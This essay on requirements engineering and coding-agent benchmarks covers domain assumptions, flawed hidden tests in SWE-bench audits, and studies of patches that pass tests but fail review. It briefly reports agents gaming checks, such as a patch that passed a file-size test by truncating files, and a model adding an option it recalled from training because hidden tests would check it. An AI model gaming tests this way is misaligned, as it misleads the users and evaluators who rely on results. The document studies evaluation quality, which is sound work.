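Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who researched requirements at AT&T Bell Laboratories, gave the standard account of why facts about the setting matter so much. Their paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) considers not only the requirement and the specification but also domain knowledge, the relevant facts about the world that are true whatever the software does. According to the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of the paper's terms for students, a programmer must be able to implement a specification directly.

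With K for the domain knowledge, S for the specification and R for the requirement, the aim is that

K ∧ S ⇒ R

If the stated facts (K) are true and the software meets its specification (S), the customer gets what they wanted (R). For the booking page, R is that a group finds its room free, and S is that the page refuses overlapping bookings for the same room. K has to include the facts that people leave when their booking ends, that nobody uses a room without booking it, and that a meeting in one room never takes up another. The folding wall makes the last of these false, so the program can pass every test of S and still not achieve R.

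Zave and Jackson had worked through a small example two years earlier. In Jackson and Zave (1995), *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, a programmer has to write the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo:

1. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins.
2. The computer can't detect an entry. It can detect a coin and a visitor's first push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier.
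3. Two facts about the turnstile close the gap. Each entry follows a push of its own, and visitors can't push a locked barrier.
4. The programmer can therefore write a specification that never mentions entries: keep the barrier locked whenever there have been as many pushes as coins. Entries can't exceed pushes and pushes can't exceed coins, so entries can't exceed coins.

If visitors could climb over the barrier, the second fact would no longer be enough. The zoo would lose money, and no test of the program would show anything wrong with it.

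The example also contains a requirement that a programmer could easily miss. The simplest rule would be that someone must enter after each coin before the next coin goes in. The zoo doesn't want that rule because it would inconvenience teachers who bring groups of children. A teacher should be able to put in 20 coins and then send 20 children through. A programmer who understood the turnstile perfectly might not think of this if they had never seen a school group arrive.

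Zave later wrote that the environment is not just the most important thing for requirements but the only thing. But the environment has no obvious boundary. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* discusses a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to move off. An engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a controller following this rule would release the brake of a parked car on a hot day. He concludes that the handbrake's designers have to consider the air conditioning, although it seems unrelated to their problem. Nobody can list every fact about a car, so somebody has to notice which ones matter, and a written description gives little help with that.

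### Clients who don't yet know what they want

In *No Silver Bullet* (1987), Frederick Brooks argues that deciding "precisely what to build" is the hardest single part of building a software system. He writes that no other part does as much damage if it goes wrong or is harder to fix later. Clients usually don't know which questions they need to answer, and they have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail to specify it. Even an instruction to make the new system work like the old manual one is too simple, he writes, because nobody ever wants exactly that.

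He also made a stronger claim, that clients, even with an engineer's help, can't specify modern software completely and correctly until they have tried some versions of it. He therefore recommended building a prototype early and letting the client use it. A prototype typically performs the main tasks but doesn't handle exceptional ones or invalid inputs. By using it, the office would soon learn that staff want to see names on the bookings, but it would learn little about what happens on the night the clocks change.

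Brooks argued from experience and did not measure how hard each part is. His stronger claim also has exceptions, such as sorting, whose two-line specification is complete, and MirrorCode, where the agent is supposed to make the new program work exactly like the old one. Still, his argument has become more relevant as coding agents have made programs cheaper to write. If an agent can write the booking page for a few dollars, most of the remaining work is deciding what the page should do.

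The usual way to buy software is to write a specification, collect bids, have the system built and install it. Brooks objected that this assumes the customer can get the specification right in advance. Most coding benchmarks make the same assumption. Their developers fix the description and the tests before the agent starts, and the agent delivers its program once.

### A small copy of Git

Git is a program that records the history of a project's folder, called a repository, as a series of snapshots, called commits. In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, the blogger jonathanpgabor describes asking OpenAI's model GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git. Another OpenAI tool, Codex, wrote some simple tests that GPT-5 mini couldn't see.

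The program passed the tests. On closer inspection, the blogger found four problems with it:

- Two problems violated the written instructions. These covered what happens to the files when a user switches to another line of work, and what the program compares when a user asks for the differences.
- One was a design choice that the blogger considered defensible.
- The last was that a user could commit and modify files outside the repository. Restoring an old snapshot could then overwrite something elsewhere on the computer.

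The first two were easy to deal with by adding tests for the instructions. The files outside the repository were harder because the instructions didn't mention them. The blogger also audits benchmarks, and would have marked a test for this behaviour as too strict in somebody else's task, since it penalises the agent for something nobody asked for.

If the instructions forbid writing outside the repository, the agent will probably obey, but the task won't show whether it would have thought of the danger itself. If the instructions cover every edge case and side effect, the task measures only how well the agent follows instructions and writes code. People who hire a programmer also want someone who will think of the edge cases, because they don't have a list to hand over.

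Benchmark developers who describe a task completely do part of the agent's work for it, but if they leave requirements out, the agent may fail hidden tests for making reasonable choices. jonathanpgabor thinks this trade-off helps explain why coding agents can improve faster on benchmarks than in everyday use. The post advises developers to leave some requirements out on purpose, especially those obvious to a human programmer, and see which ones the agents miss.

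After a test for the problem was added, the blogger tried a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex. It did better than GPT-5 mini on average, but it still allowed files outside the repository in 75% of its runs. The blogger mentions only a couple of runs, but a 75% rate requires at least four. Three failures out of four are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the figure is better evidence that the problem existed than of how common it is now.

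A reader of the post questioned whether leaving out the check was a failure. A reasonable developer might agree that the program should eventually block such files and still omit the check from a first version, particularly without knowing what the program was for. The reader expected the agents to do much better if the request said that a large company would depend on the code. An easy test would be to run the same task with and without that sentence. If the sentence made the agents add the check, they knew about the danger and had judged it unimportant. If they still left the check out, they had probably overlooked the danger.

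The disagreement shows how hard it is to say what all programmers assume. A hidden test for bookings that survive a restart seems fair, because it checks knowledge that any programmer should have. The rule about files outside a repository is a borderline case of such knowledge. A test for the folding wall is unfair unless the agent has some way to learn about the wall, and a test for names on bookings would be unfair to anyone. A benchmark's developers could give the bare description to several experienced programmers and test only what nearly all of them provide, but this would make each task much more expensive.

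### Two audits by OpenAI

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a problem that one person reported and another fixed. The agent receives the original report and the code from before the fix. The agent's own fix must pass all the hidden tests, which check that it works and that it hasn't broken anything else.

These reports were not meant to be complete descriptions. The people working on a project often settled the details in long discussions, and the tests that came with the fix checked the particular change they had agreed on. An agent that reads only the report doesn't know what they decided.

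OpenAI tried to remove such cases in 2024. It had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which it published as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many such cases remained after the review. At least six engineers had examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and another team had checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

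The 59.4% applies only to the selected tasks, and the selection favoured faulty ones because a task that rejects correct solutions is more likely to be among those a model fails. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would be faulty. The true figure is probably higher, because a model can also pass a faulty task.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited that as well. The results appeared in July 2026 in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. This time the selection didn't depend only on which tasks a model had failed. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

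- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This method found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task, starting from the description, the tests and the original fix. This method found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

Neither method covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both would miss any faults in them. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

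The audit sorts most of the faults into four categories. The first two examples below come from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI called the same categories "narrow" and "wide".

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the code that the description doesn't mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to show the types that programmers had noted in their code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description. A solution that worked perfectly but used another name would fail.
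- **Underspecified prompts** leave out behaviour that the tests check and that the agent can't reasonably infer. One original fix had corrected three separate problems in a mathematical function. The description covered only one of them, a missing solution of zero, but the tests covered all three. Models often made the fix they were asked for and then failed.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass. The test that requests the same meeting room twice for the same hour has this fault, because it accepts a page that compares only start times.
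- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the program had to write out entries from a table of contents. The examples in the description began with one space, and the hidden tests required two.

Overly strict tests were the most common fault in the first audit, affecting 35.5% of the 138 problems. Tests for behaviour the task description didn't mention affected 18.8%, and another 5.1% had other faults.

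The audits show that hidden tests often reject reasonable choices, even after experts have reviewed the tasks. They are weaker evidence for the other half of the dilemma, that a fuller description can tell an agent something a good programmer should think of alone. A developer could repair most of these examples without giving such things away. The tests for the diagram tool could examine the finished diagram instead of looking for a function by name, the description of the mathematical function could list all three problems, and someone could delete a space. Stating the rule about files outside the repository would give away something the agent should think of, but the audits don't show how many of the faulty tasks are like it.

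Whether an agent could "reasonably infer" a requirement is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code because nearby files and a project's conventions often settle what a description leaves open. The engineers still judged more tasks to be broken than the agents did, and they often chose several categories for one task. They named low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

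### How models pass unfair tests

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is surprising if about 30% of its tasks are broken. At 80.3%, a model fails 144 of the 731 tasks. If 200 to 249 tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 to 105 of them. Low-coverage tests can explain 30 to 69 of these passes, depending on which review is right. That leaves at least 26 to 36 tasks that the model passed even though the description and the tests didn't match.

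Some of these passes may be lucky guesses, where a model happens to choose the function name that the tests require. Others may occur because the model remembers the original project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the option from a later release of the software and added it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

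An unfair test therefore gives an advantage to models that saw the original code during training, rather than just lowering every model's score by the same amount. In a separate check, OpenAI got models from three companies to reproduce details of the original fixes or descriptions for some tasks. It found fewer and milder cases of such reproduction in SWE-Bench Pro.

### Letting the agent ask

A programmer who receives a vague request can ask the client what it means. A benchmark could likewise give the agent a short request and let it question someone who knows the full requirements. The description then wouldn't have to mention files outside the repository, because agents that asked about them would get an answer.

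Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ICAE-Bench*, built a benchmark of this kind from 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. They prepared and ran each task as follows:

1. An AI agent studies a project whose own tests all pass. It writes a detailed requirements document and converts the tests into pairs of inputs and expected outputs, so that a solution can use any programming language or internal structure.
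2. The developers add further tests of boundary values and other difficult cases. The original project has to pass every one.
3. They reduce the document to a vague request. The documents average 6,764 tokens and the requests 276, or about 4% as much. The omitted details go into a set of records, each with a prepared answer.
4. The coding agent receives the request and may ask up to 16 questions while it builds the program. Another AI model plays the client. It can only give prepared answers, covering at most three points at a time, or a standard reply if no record fits the question.
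5. Hidden tests check the finished program in a fresh environment.

The restriction in the fourth step keeps the simulated client from inventing requirements or revealing the tests. Each request leaves out slightly more than 20 points on average, and an agent that asks the right questions can recover them all with 16.

Of the six models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest test pass rate, at 38.2%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 37.2%. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of 480 programs passed every test. The agents did ask questions, and GPT-5.5 recovered about 74% of the missing points, compared with about 70% for Claude Opus 4.8, but passed slightly fewer tests.

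Missing information was only part of the problem. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, Peng and colleagues added all the prepared answers to the request before the agent started, so it had nothing left to ask. Four of the six models still did worse than they did with the original document, which contained the same requirements in a coherent text instead of separate answers.

More questions didn't reliably help either. The model GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests in the subset with a limit of 8 questions and 37.4% with a limit of 16. With a limit of 24, it recovered more of the missing points but passed only 34.4%. A larger share of its questions got the standard reply, and it had more scattered answers to combine. These figures come from one model and 50 projects, and the drop may be chance.

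Giving the agent something to run helped much more. The requirements documents include a few examples of inputs and outputs, which the agent can normally get by asking. When Peng and colleagues put the same examples in GLM-5.1's working folder as ready-made test files, its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent recovered slightly fewer of the missing points than before, but it also passed more of the tests it had never seen. This experiment supports Greenblatt's view of self-checking. It also means that poor questions alone can't explain a low score on ICAE-Bench.

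Asking questions doesn't fully remove the fairness problem. The extra boundary tests had to pass on the original project, but the behaviour they check may not appear in the document or in any prepared answer. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 35.5% of these tests, compared with 41.4% of those converted from the original projects. The boundary tests may be harder, or some may check behaviour that no question would have revealed.

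When a smaller model simulated the client, GLM-5.1 recovered more of the missing points, 75.2% instead of 63.8%, but its pass rate fell from 37.4% to 27.4%. An agent's score on this benchmark therefore depends partly on a client that its developers don't control, as it would in a real project.

More importantly, the simulated client, unlike a real one, has a prepared answer for every point that the developers removed, because a finished program already existed and somebody had made all the decisions. ICAE-Bench can therefore test whether an agent asks about things the client knows, such as the folding wall, but not how it handles the situation Brooks described, in which the client has never considered the question. For example, the office might have said no if asked on the first day whether bookings should show names.

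## What is wrong with code that passes its tests?

Code that passes every test can still behave wrongly in situations the tests don't cover. It can also behave correctly but be so badly written that the program's maintainers reject it. Suppose an agent fixes the booking page's overlap check by pasting the corrected lines into five places. The page now handles every booking correctly, but the next programmer who changes the rule will have to find all five copies.

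Most of the evidence on both problems comes from SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, where the agent writes a patch (a change to an existing program). The fix by the project's own developers serves as the reference patch.

### Writing stronger tests for old tasks

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests wanted to check their own patches and had little reason to think about other people's mistakes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Agents submitted 25 patches without the conversion, and all passed. They would fail for a user whose settings give the password as the number 12345.

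SWE-ABS is a system that looks for such gaps and writes tests to close them. It mostly relies on GPT-5 and works as follows:

1. The model reads the problem report, the reference patch and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then loosens any new test that demands an incidental detail of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
2. A tool finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them. The model writes tests for any of these lines that no test runs yet.
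3. The model writes variants of the reference patch, called mutants, with subtle faults that the original tests miss. Three AI judges vote on whether each mutant really behaves differently from the reference patch.
4. If a faulty mutant passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If a mutant that works correctly fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

For the booking page, the third step might produce the version that compares only start times, and the fourth would then add a request for 10:30.

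Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent fell to fifth place as its score dropped from 78.8% (394 solved tasks) to 62.2% (311). Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 on a sample of 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, so harder tasks evidently don't come with stronger tests.

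Simply asking for more tests had most of the effect, exposing at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Targeting lines that no test had run increased this to 198, and adding the mutants increased it to 251. As with the C compilers that Csmith tested, running more of the code revealed little by itself.

Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by cause. In 47, the logic was wrong. Another 35 were incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed edge cases. Only 14 had a narrower error, such as a number where the program needed text or a loop that ran once too often. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had already added about 80 times as many tests to popular benchmarks of small functions, in a project called EvalPlus, and found that the original tests accepted wrong solutions.

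### Searching each patch for a fault

SWE-ABS writes its tests before it sees any agent's patch, so it has to guess where agents will go wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, describe a system that examines each passing patch individually. It tries to find what they call a witness test, which must meet three conditions:

1. The test checks something that the task description requires.
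2. The reference patch passes it.
3. The agent's patch fails it.

The first two conditions guard against different mistakes. An AI model that writes tests from the description alone may write one that requires a wrong answer, and running the test on the reference patch will usually reveal this. A model that only looks for differences from the reference patch may penalise an agent for a choice that the description leaves open.

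An AI agent splits the description into separate requirements and notes which ones the original tests cover. It then looks through the patch for code that the tests never run, and for signs of cheating such as stored answers. When it suspects a fault, it writes a test and runs it on both the patch and the reference patch. A second agent compares the test with the description, without using the reference patch as a source of requirements, and discards the test if it requires something the description doesn't.

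In one task, the agent had to extend a small programming language so that a program could replace the items of a list in steps, including backwards. One patch copied the new values into the list one at a time. When a program reverses a list onto itself, this patch overwrites values it has not yet copied, so 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 1. The original tests missed the bug because they always took the new values from a separate list. In another task, a test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. One patch passed by cutting off the end of the file whenever it was too long, which made the file impossible to decompress.

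Yao and colleagues applied the method to 4,487 passing attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks and found a witness test against 1,545 of them (34.4%). The last column shows the share of all attempts counted as successful before and after the audit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Passing attempts | Refuted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
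| SkillsBench (coding tasks) | 13 | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 2 | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| All five | 1,359 | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted attempts. The share across the other four benchmarks was 18.6%. DeepSWE's result is surprising because its developers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that SWE-bench had inherited.

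### How many of the rejected patches are really wrong?

On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS rejected 19.8% of passing patches and TestJack rejected 7.6%. Part of the difference may come from the models, since SWE-ABS tested patches by 30 agents from 2025 or earlier and TestJack tested patches by the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol. The systems also apply different standards. SWE-ABS takes its expected results from the reference patch, while TestJack also requires the description to support them. Yao and colleagues ran both systems on the other three benchmarks for which they had many attempts per task or a small set of tasks. SWE-ABS rejected 248 patches there, and TestJack's full audit agreed with about half of those rejections.

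Knowing that their tests might be too strict, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand. They found new tests tied to the reference patch in 53 tasks and corrected those tests before calculating the results. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, point out that 53 out of 500 is the share of tasks with faulty tests and doesn't measure the share of good patches that the tests rejected.

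TestJack also has a cheaper version, which audits a few randomly chosen patches for each task and reuses the resulting tests on the rest. On the same three benchmarks, it cost 84.6% less than the full audit but rejected more patches (1,863 versus 1,265). The two versions agreed on only about 916 rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions. A test can be fair for the patch that prompted it but check a debatable requirement when reused on another. Both versions depend on an AI model's reading of what the description requires, so a figure like 34.4% is less exact than it looks.

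People also find these cases hard to judge. Wu and colleagues recount an earlier study, PatchDiff, which compared 877 passing patches with the reference patches and found suspicious differences in 260. Reviewers examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51. PatchDiff's firmest result, which didn't depend on reviewers' judgement, is that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed when its developers ran all the projects' existing tests.

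Extra tests can only lower a score, because a patch has to pass the old tests before anyone applies the new ones. SWE-ABS and TestJack therefore correct false passes but not false fails. If many of a benchmark's original tests reject reasonable solutions, as OpenAI found in its audits, the corrected score may be too low. On SWE-Bench Pro, an estimated 36.4% of attempts passed both the original tests and TestJack's audit, but the share of acceptable attempts could be higher.

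### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent working on a real project usually has no hidden tests, so it writes its own and may stop when they pass. A common way to check such a test is to run it on the old code, where it should fail, and on the reference patch, where it should pass. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter check in *SWEPATCHTEST*. They collected 82,579 patches by coding agents for 619 tasks, and counted the 27,749 that had passed the official tests as correct and the other 54,830 as incorrect. They then had an agent write tests for each task and ran those tests on every patch.

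| Model | Tasks where the tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with no mistakes at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The last column is a severe standard because one wrong verdict fails the whole task, and an average task has about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. If the verdicts were independent, an agent would need 99.5% accuracy to have an even chance of getting a whole task right. The differences between the top three models in this column may be due to chance. The middle columns matter more for an agent that relies on its own tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught most incorrect patches but rejected half of the correct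 ones, so an agent that trusted them would often keep changing code that already worked.

One of the tasks concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start if a user listed more than one default network address. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests correctly failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch. But they didn't check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so they accepted a patch that counted as incorrect. They also required an error if the list was empty, which the official tests don't, so they rejected a patch that counted as correct. The problem report doesn't specify the order of the addresses or what should happen if the list is empty.

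As this example shows, "correct" here means only that a patch passed the official tests, and some of these labels are probably wrong. DeepSWE contributed 110 of the 619 tasks, and on those, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted only 34.3% of the supposedly correct patches. Some of the rejected patches may have been faulty rather than wrongly failed, since TestJack refuted 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE. Lu and colleagues tried to filter out tasks with weak official tests, but this removed only three of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

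Another problem is that revising a patch until it passes the agent's own tests may not make it correct. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, models wrote patches for 449 tasks, then revised them using the results of AI-written tests. Before the revisions, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed the AI-written tests, but 50 of these failed the hidden tests. Afterwards, 251 passed the AI-written tests, but 64 of these failed the hidden ones. The revisions therefore produced a net gain of 8 patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the AI-written tests. GPT-4o's results were similar, with net gains of 9 and 13. Both models are now old, and the experiment used only one method of revision.

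Many of the tests that coding agents write check very little. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) classified 86,156 changes to test files that five agents had submitted to open-source projects. In 80.2% of them, the explicit checks on the program's results were weak or missing. A test without such a check can catch little more than a crash. Banik classified the tests by how they were written and didn't measure how many faults they catch.

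Agents can learn to write better tests. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on the examples of test-writing whose tests best separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The share of tasks with no mistakes rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, and the share of SWE-bench Multilingual tasks the model solved rose from 55.1% to 63.3%. This fits Greenblatt's view that self-checking matters a great deal, although the model had also received more training than the version it was compared with.

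### Working code that nobody would merge

In an open-source project, a programmer usually submits a patch as a pull request, which the project's maintainers review and, if they approve, merge into the main version of the program. Maintainers care about how the code behaves, but they also have to read, test and change it for years.

METR first examined this difference in its August 2025 *Research Update*, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

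METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. Of those four, one had a fault in its main function, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch ready to merge, about a third of the time the original task had taken.

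Four passing patches are too few to support a general rate. If half of all passing patches were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain no mergeable patches about 6% of the time. The reviewers also were not the projects' maintainers, and the two projects have unusually high standards. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but it led METR to run a larger one.

### What four maintainers decided

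For the second study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches, which covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

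Maintainers disagree with each other, and the same maintainer might reject a perfectly good patch on a bad day. To estimate this effect, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' results by 0.68:

adjusted rate = share of patches merged ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches merged would get an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written patches as often as good human ones, and that they never merge bad patches. If they merged 10% of bad patches, a 34% merge rate would mean that about 41% of the model's patches were good, so the adjustment may overstate how many good patches models write.

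METR found that, even with the correction, maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automatic tests did. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Failed function.** The patch didn't solve the reported problem, or it had bugs.
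- **Damage to other code.** The patch solved the problem but broke something else in the project.
- **Poor quality.** The code was too long, for example, or ignored the project's conventions.

Only the first two mean that the software behaves wrongly. Half the passing patches were unfit to merge, but that doesn't mean half were incorrect, so the figure isn't comparable with the rejection rates from SWE-ABS or TestJack.

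The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

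METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time, depended heavily on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when tests graded its code and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length.

The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer reviewing the patches, so the difference may reflect the reviewer as much as the code.

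METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't have written acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and couldn't revise its patch after review, as a human developer normally would. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The review was somewhat artificial, since the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four passing patches in the earlier study.

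The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, from 27 tasks, that had failed the automatic tests. A maintainer thought the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of those tasks. OpenAI found unfair tests far more often, but it looked at tasks that a model had repeatedly failed. METR didn't choose its 31 patches at random either, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

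### Newer models and real projects

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. METR's data suggest that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. When it included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

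The blog Entropic Thoughts went further with the same results. It found that a constant merge rate fitted the later models better than a rising one, and argued that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Five models are far too few to establish that. Models could also have improved while their merge rate stayed constant, if patches that didn't work gave way to patches that worked but were badly written. The blog acknowledged that nobody had yet measured merge rates as carefully for subsequent models.

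Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, compared Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4, and a later DeepSeek model with an earlier one. The later models solved more tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair solved, two tools that look for security and maintenance problems found no significant difference. But the tools reported no change for most patches, and they can't check whether a patch follows a project's conventions, so a maintainer might have noticed improvements that the tools missed.

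Records from real projects include newer agents, but a decision to merge is a poor measure of correctness. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 717 pull requests by agents and concludes that the outcome alone is not enough to judge how well the agent did. Some rejections had more to do with how the project was run than with the code, and others had no recorded reason. Some patches succeeded partly because of a reviewer's comments or corrections.

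Maintainers also merge patches that don't work as described. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied patches meant to make programs faster. Projects merged 41% of the patches written by agents and 80% of those written by people. When the researchers measured 30 merged patches, 18 delivered the described improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of 28 merged patches with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests couldn't show that the patch worked.

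*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests by agents after they were merged. The odds that one later needed a fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. At the time of merging, the pull requests that would need a fix looked almost the same as the rest. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits in the pull request.

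## What does real use reveal that testing misses?

A change that looks sound when a project merges it can still fail once people use the program. Users run the program far more often than testers do, use its features in different proportions than a test suite does, and run it on computers its developers have never seen.

### A one-in-a-million fault

Suppose a fault occurs in one session in a million. A tester who runs 1,000 sessions has a 0.1% chance of seeing it, and would need about three million sessions for a 95% chance. In a service with ten million daily sessions, it will occur about ten times a day.

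A fault that affects one booking in a million would occur about once every 50 years in an office that makes 80 bookings a day. If the developer sold the page to 10,000 such offices, the fault would occur about four times a week across all of them, often enough to be a regular nuisance for the developer.

In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published a study of how often faults in the company's large software products caused failures. About a third of the faults were so rare that a single user would encounter each one about once in 5,000 years on average. Only about 2% would affect that user more often than once in 50 years. IBM could learn about the rare faults because many customers ran the same software. Across 10,000 installations, a fault that one user would encounter once in 5,000 years turns up twice a year on average.

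The number of faults that developers repair is a poor guide to how much more reliable a program has become. Suppose 33 faults each cause a user one failure every 5,000 years, and two others each cause one every five years. Repairing the two would prevent a failure every two and a half years, while repairing all 33 would prevent only one in about 150 years.

Adams also accounted for the errors that repairs introduce. He found that most of the benefit of installing repairs in advance came from a few frequent faults that customers found early. After hundreds of months of use, a typical user would do better to install most repairs only after the fault had caused trouble. Coding agents have made repairs easier to produce, but they also break working code, so the trade-off still applies.

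### Two offices, two reliability figures

How often a program fails also depends on what people do with it. John Musa, a software reliability specialist, called this the operational profile, which he defined as the complete set of a program's functions with their probabilities of occurrence (Musa, 1999). In his example of a call-forwarding system, 15% of operations are fax calls and 18% are answered voice calls that involve no pager. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* describes an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when it is complete, so auditing part of the phone number database also counts, although no caller asks for it.

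Suppose two offices install the same booking page. The first mostly books single meetings, and the second mostly books weekly ones:

| Operation | Chance of failure | Share of use, first office | Share of use, second office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a single meeting | 0.01% | 94% | 40% |
| Book a weekly meeting | 0.5% | 5% | 55% |
| Print the monthly report | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| **All operations** | | **0.054% fail** | **0.38% fail** |

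The last row is the sum of each operation's chance of failure multiplied by its share of use. The page is 99.95% reliable in the first office and 99.62% reliable in the second. At 80 operations a day, the first office has a failure about once every 23 working days, and the second about once every three.

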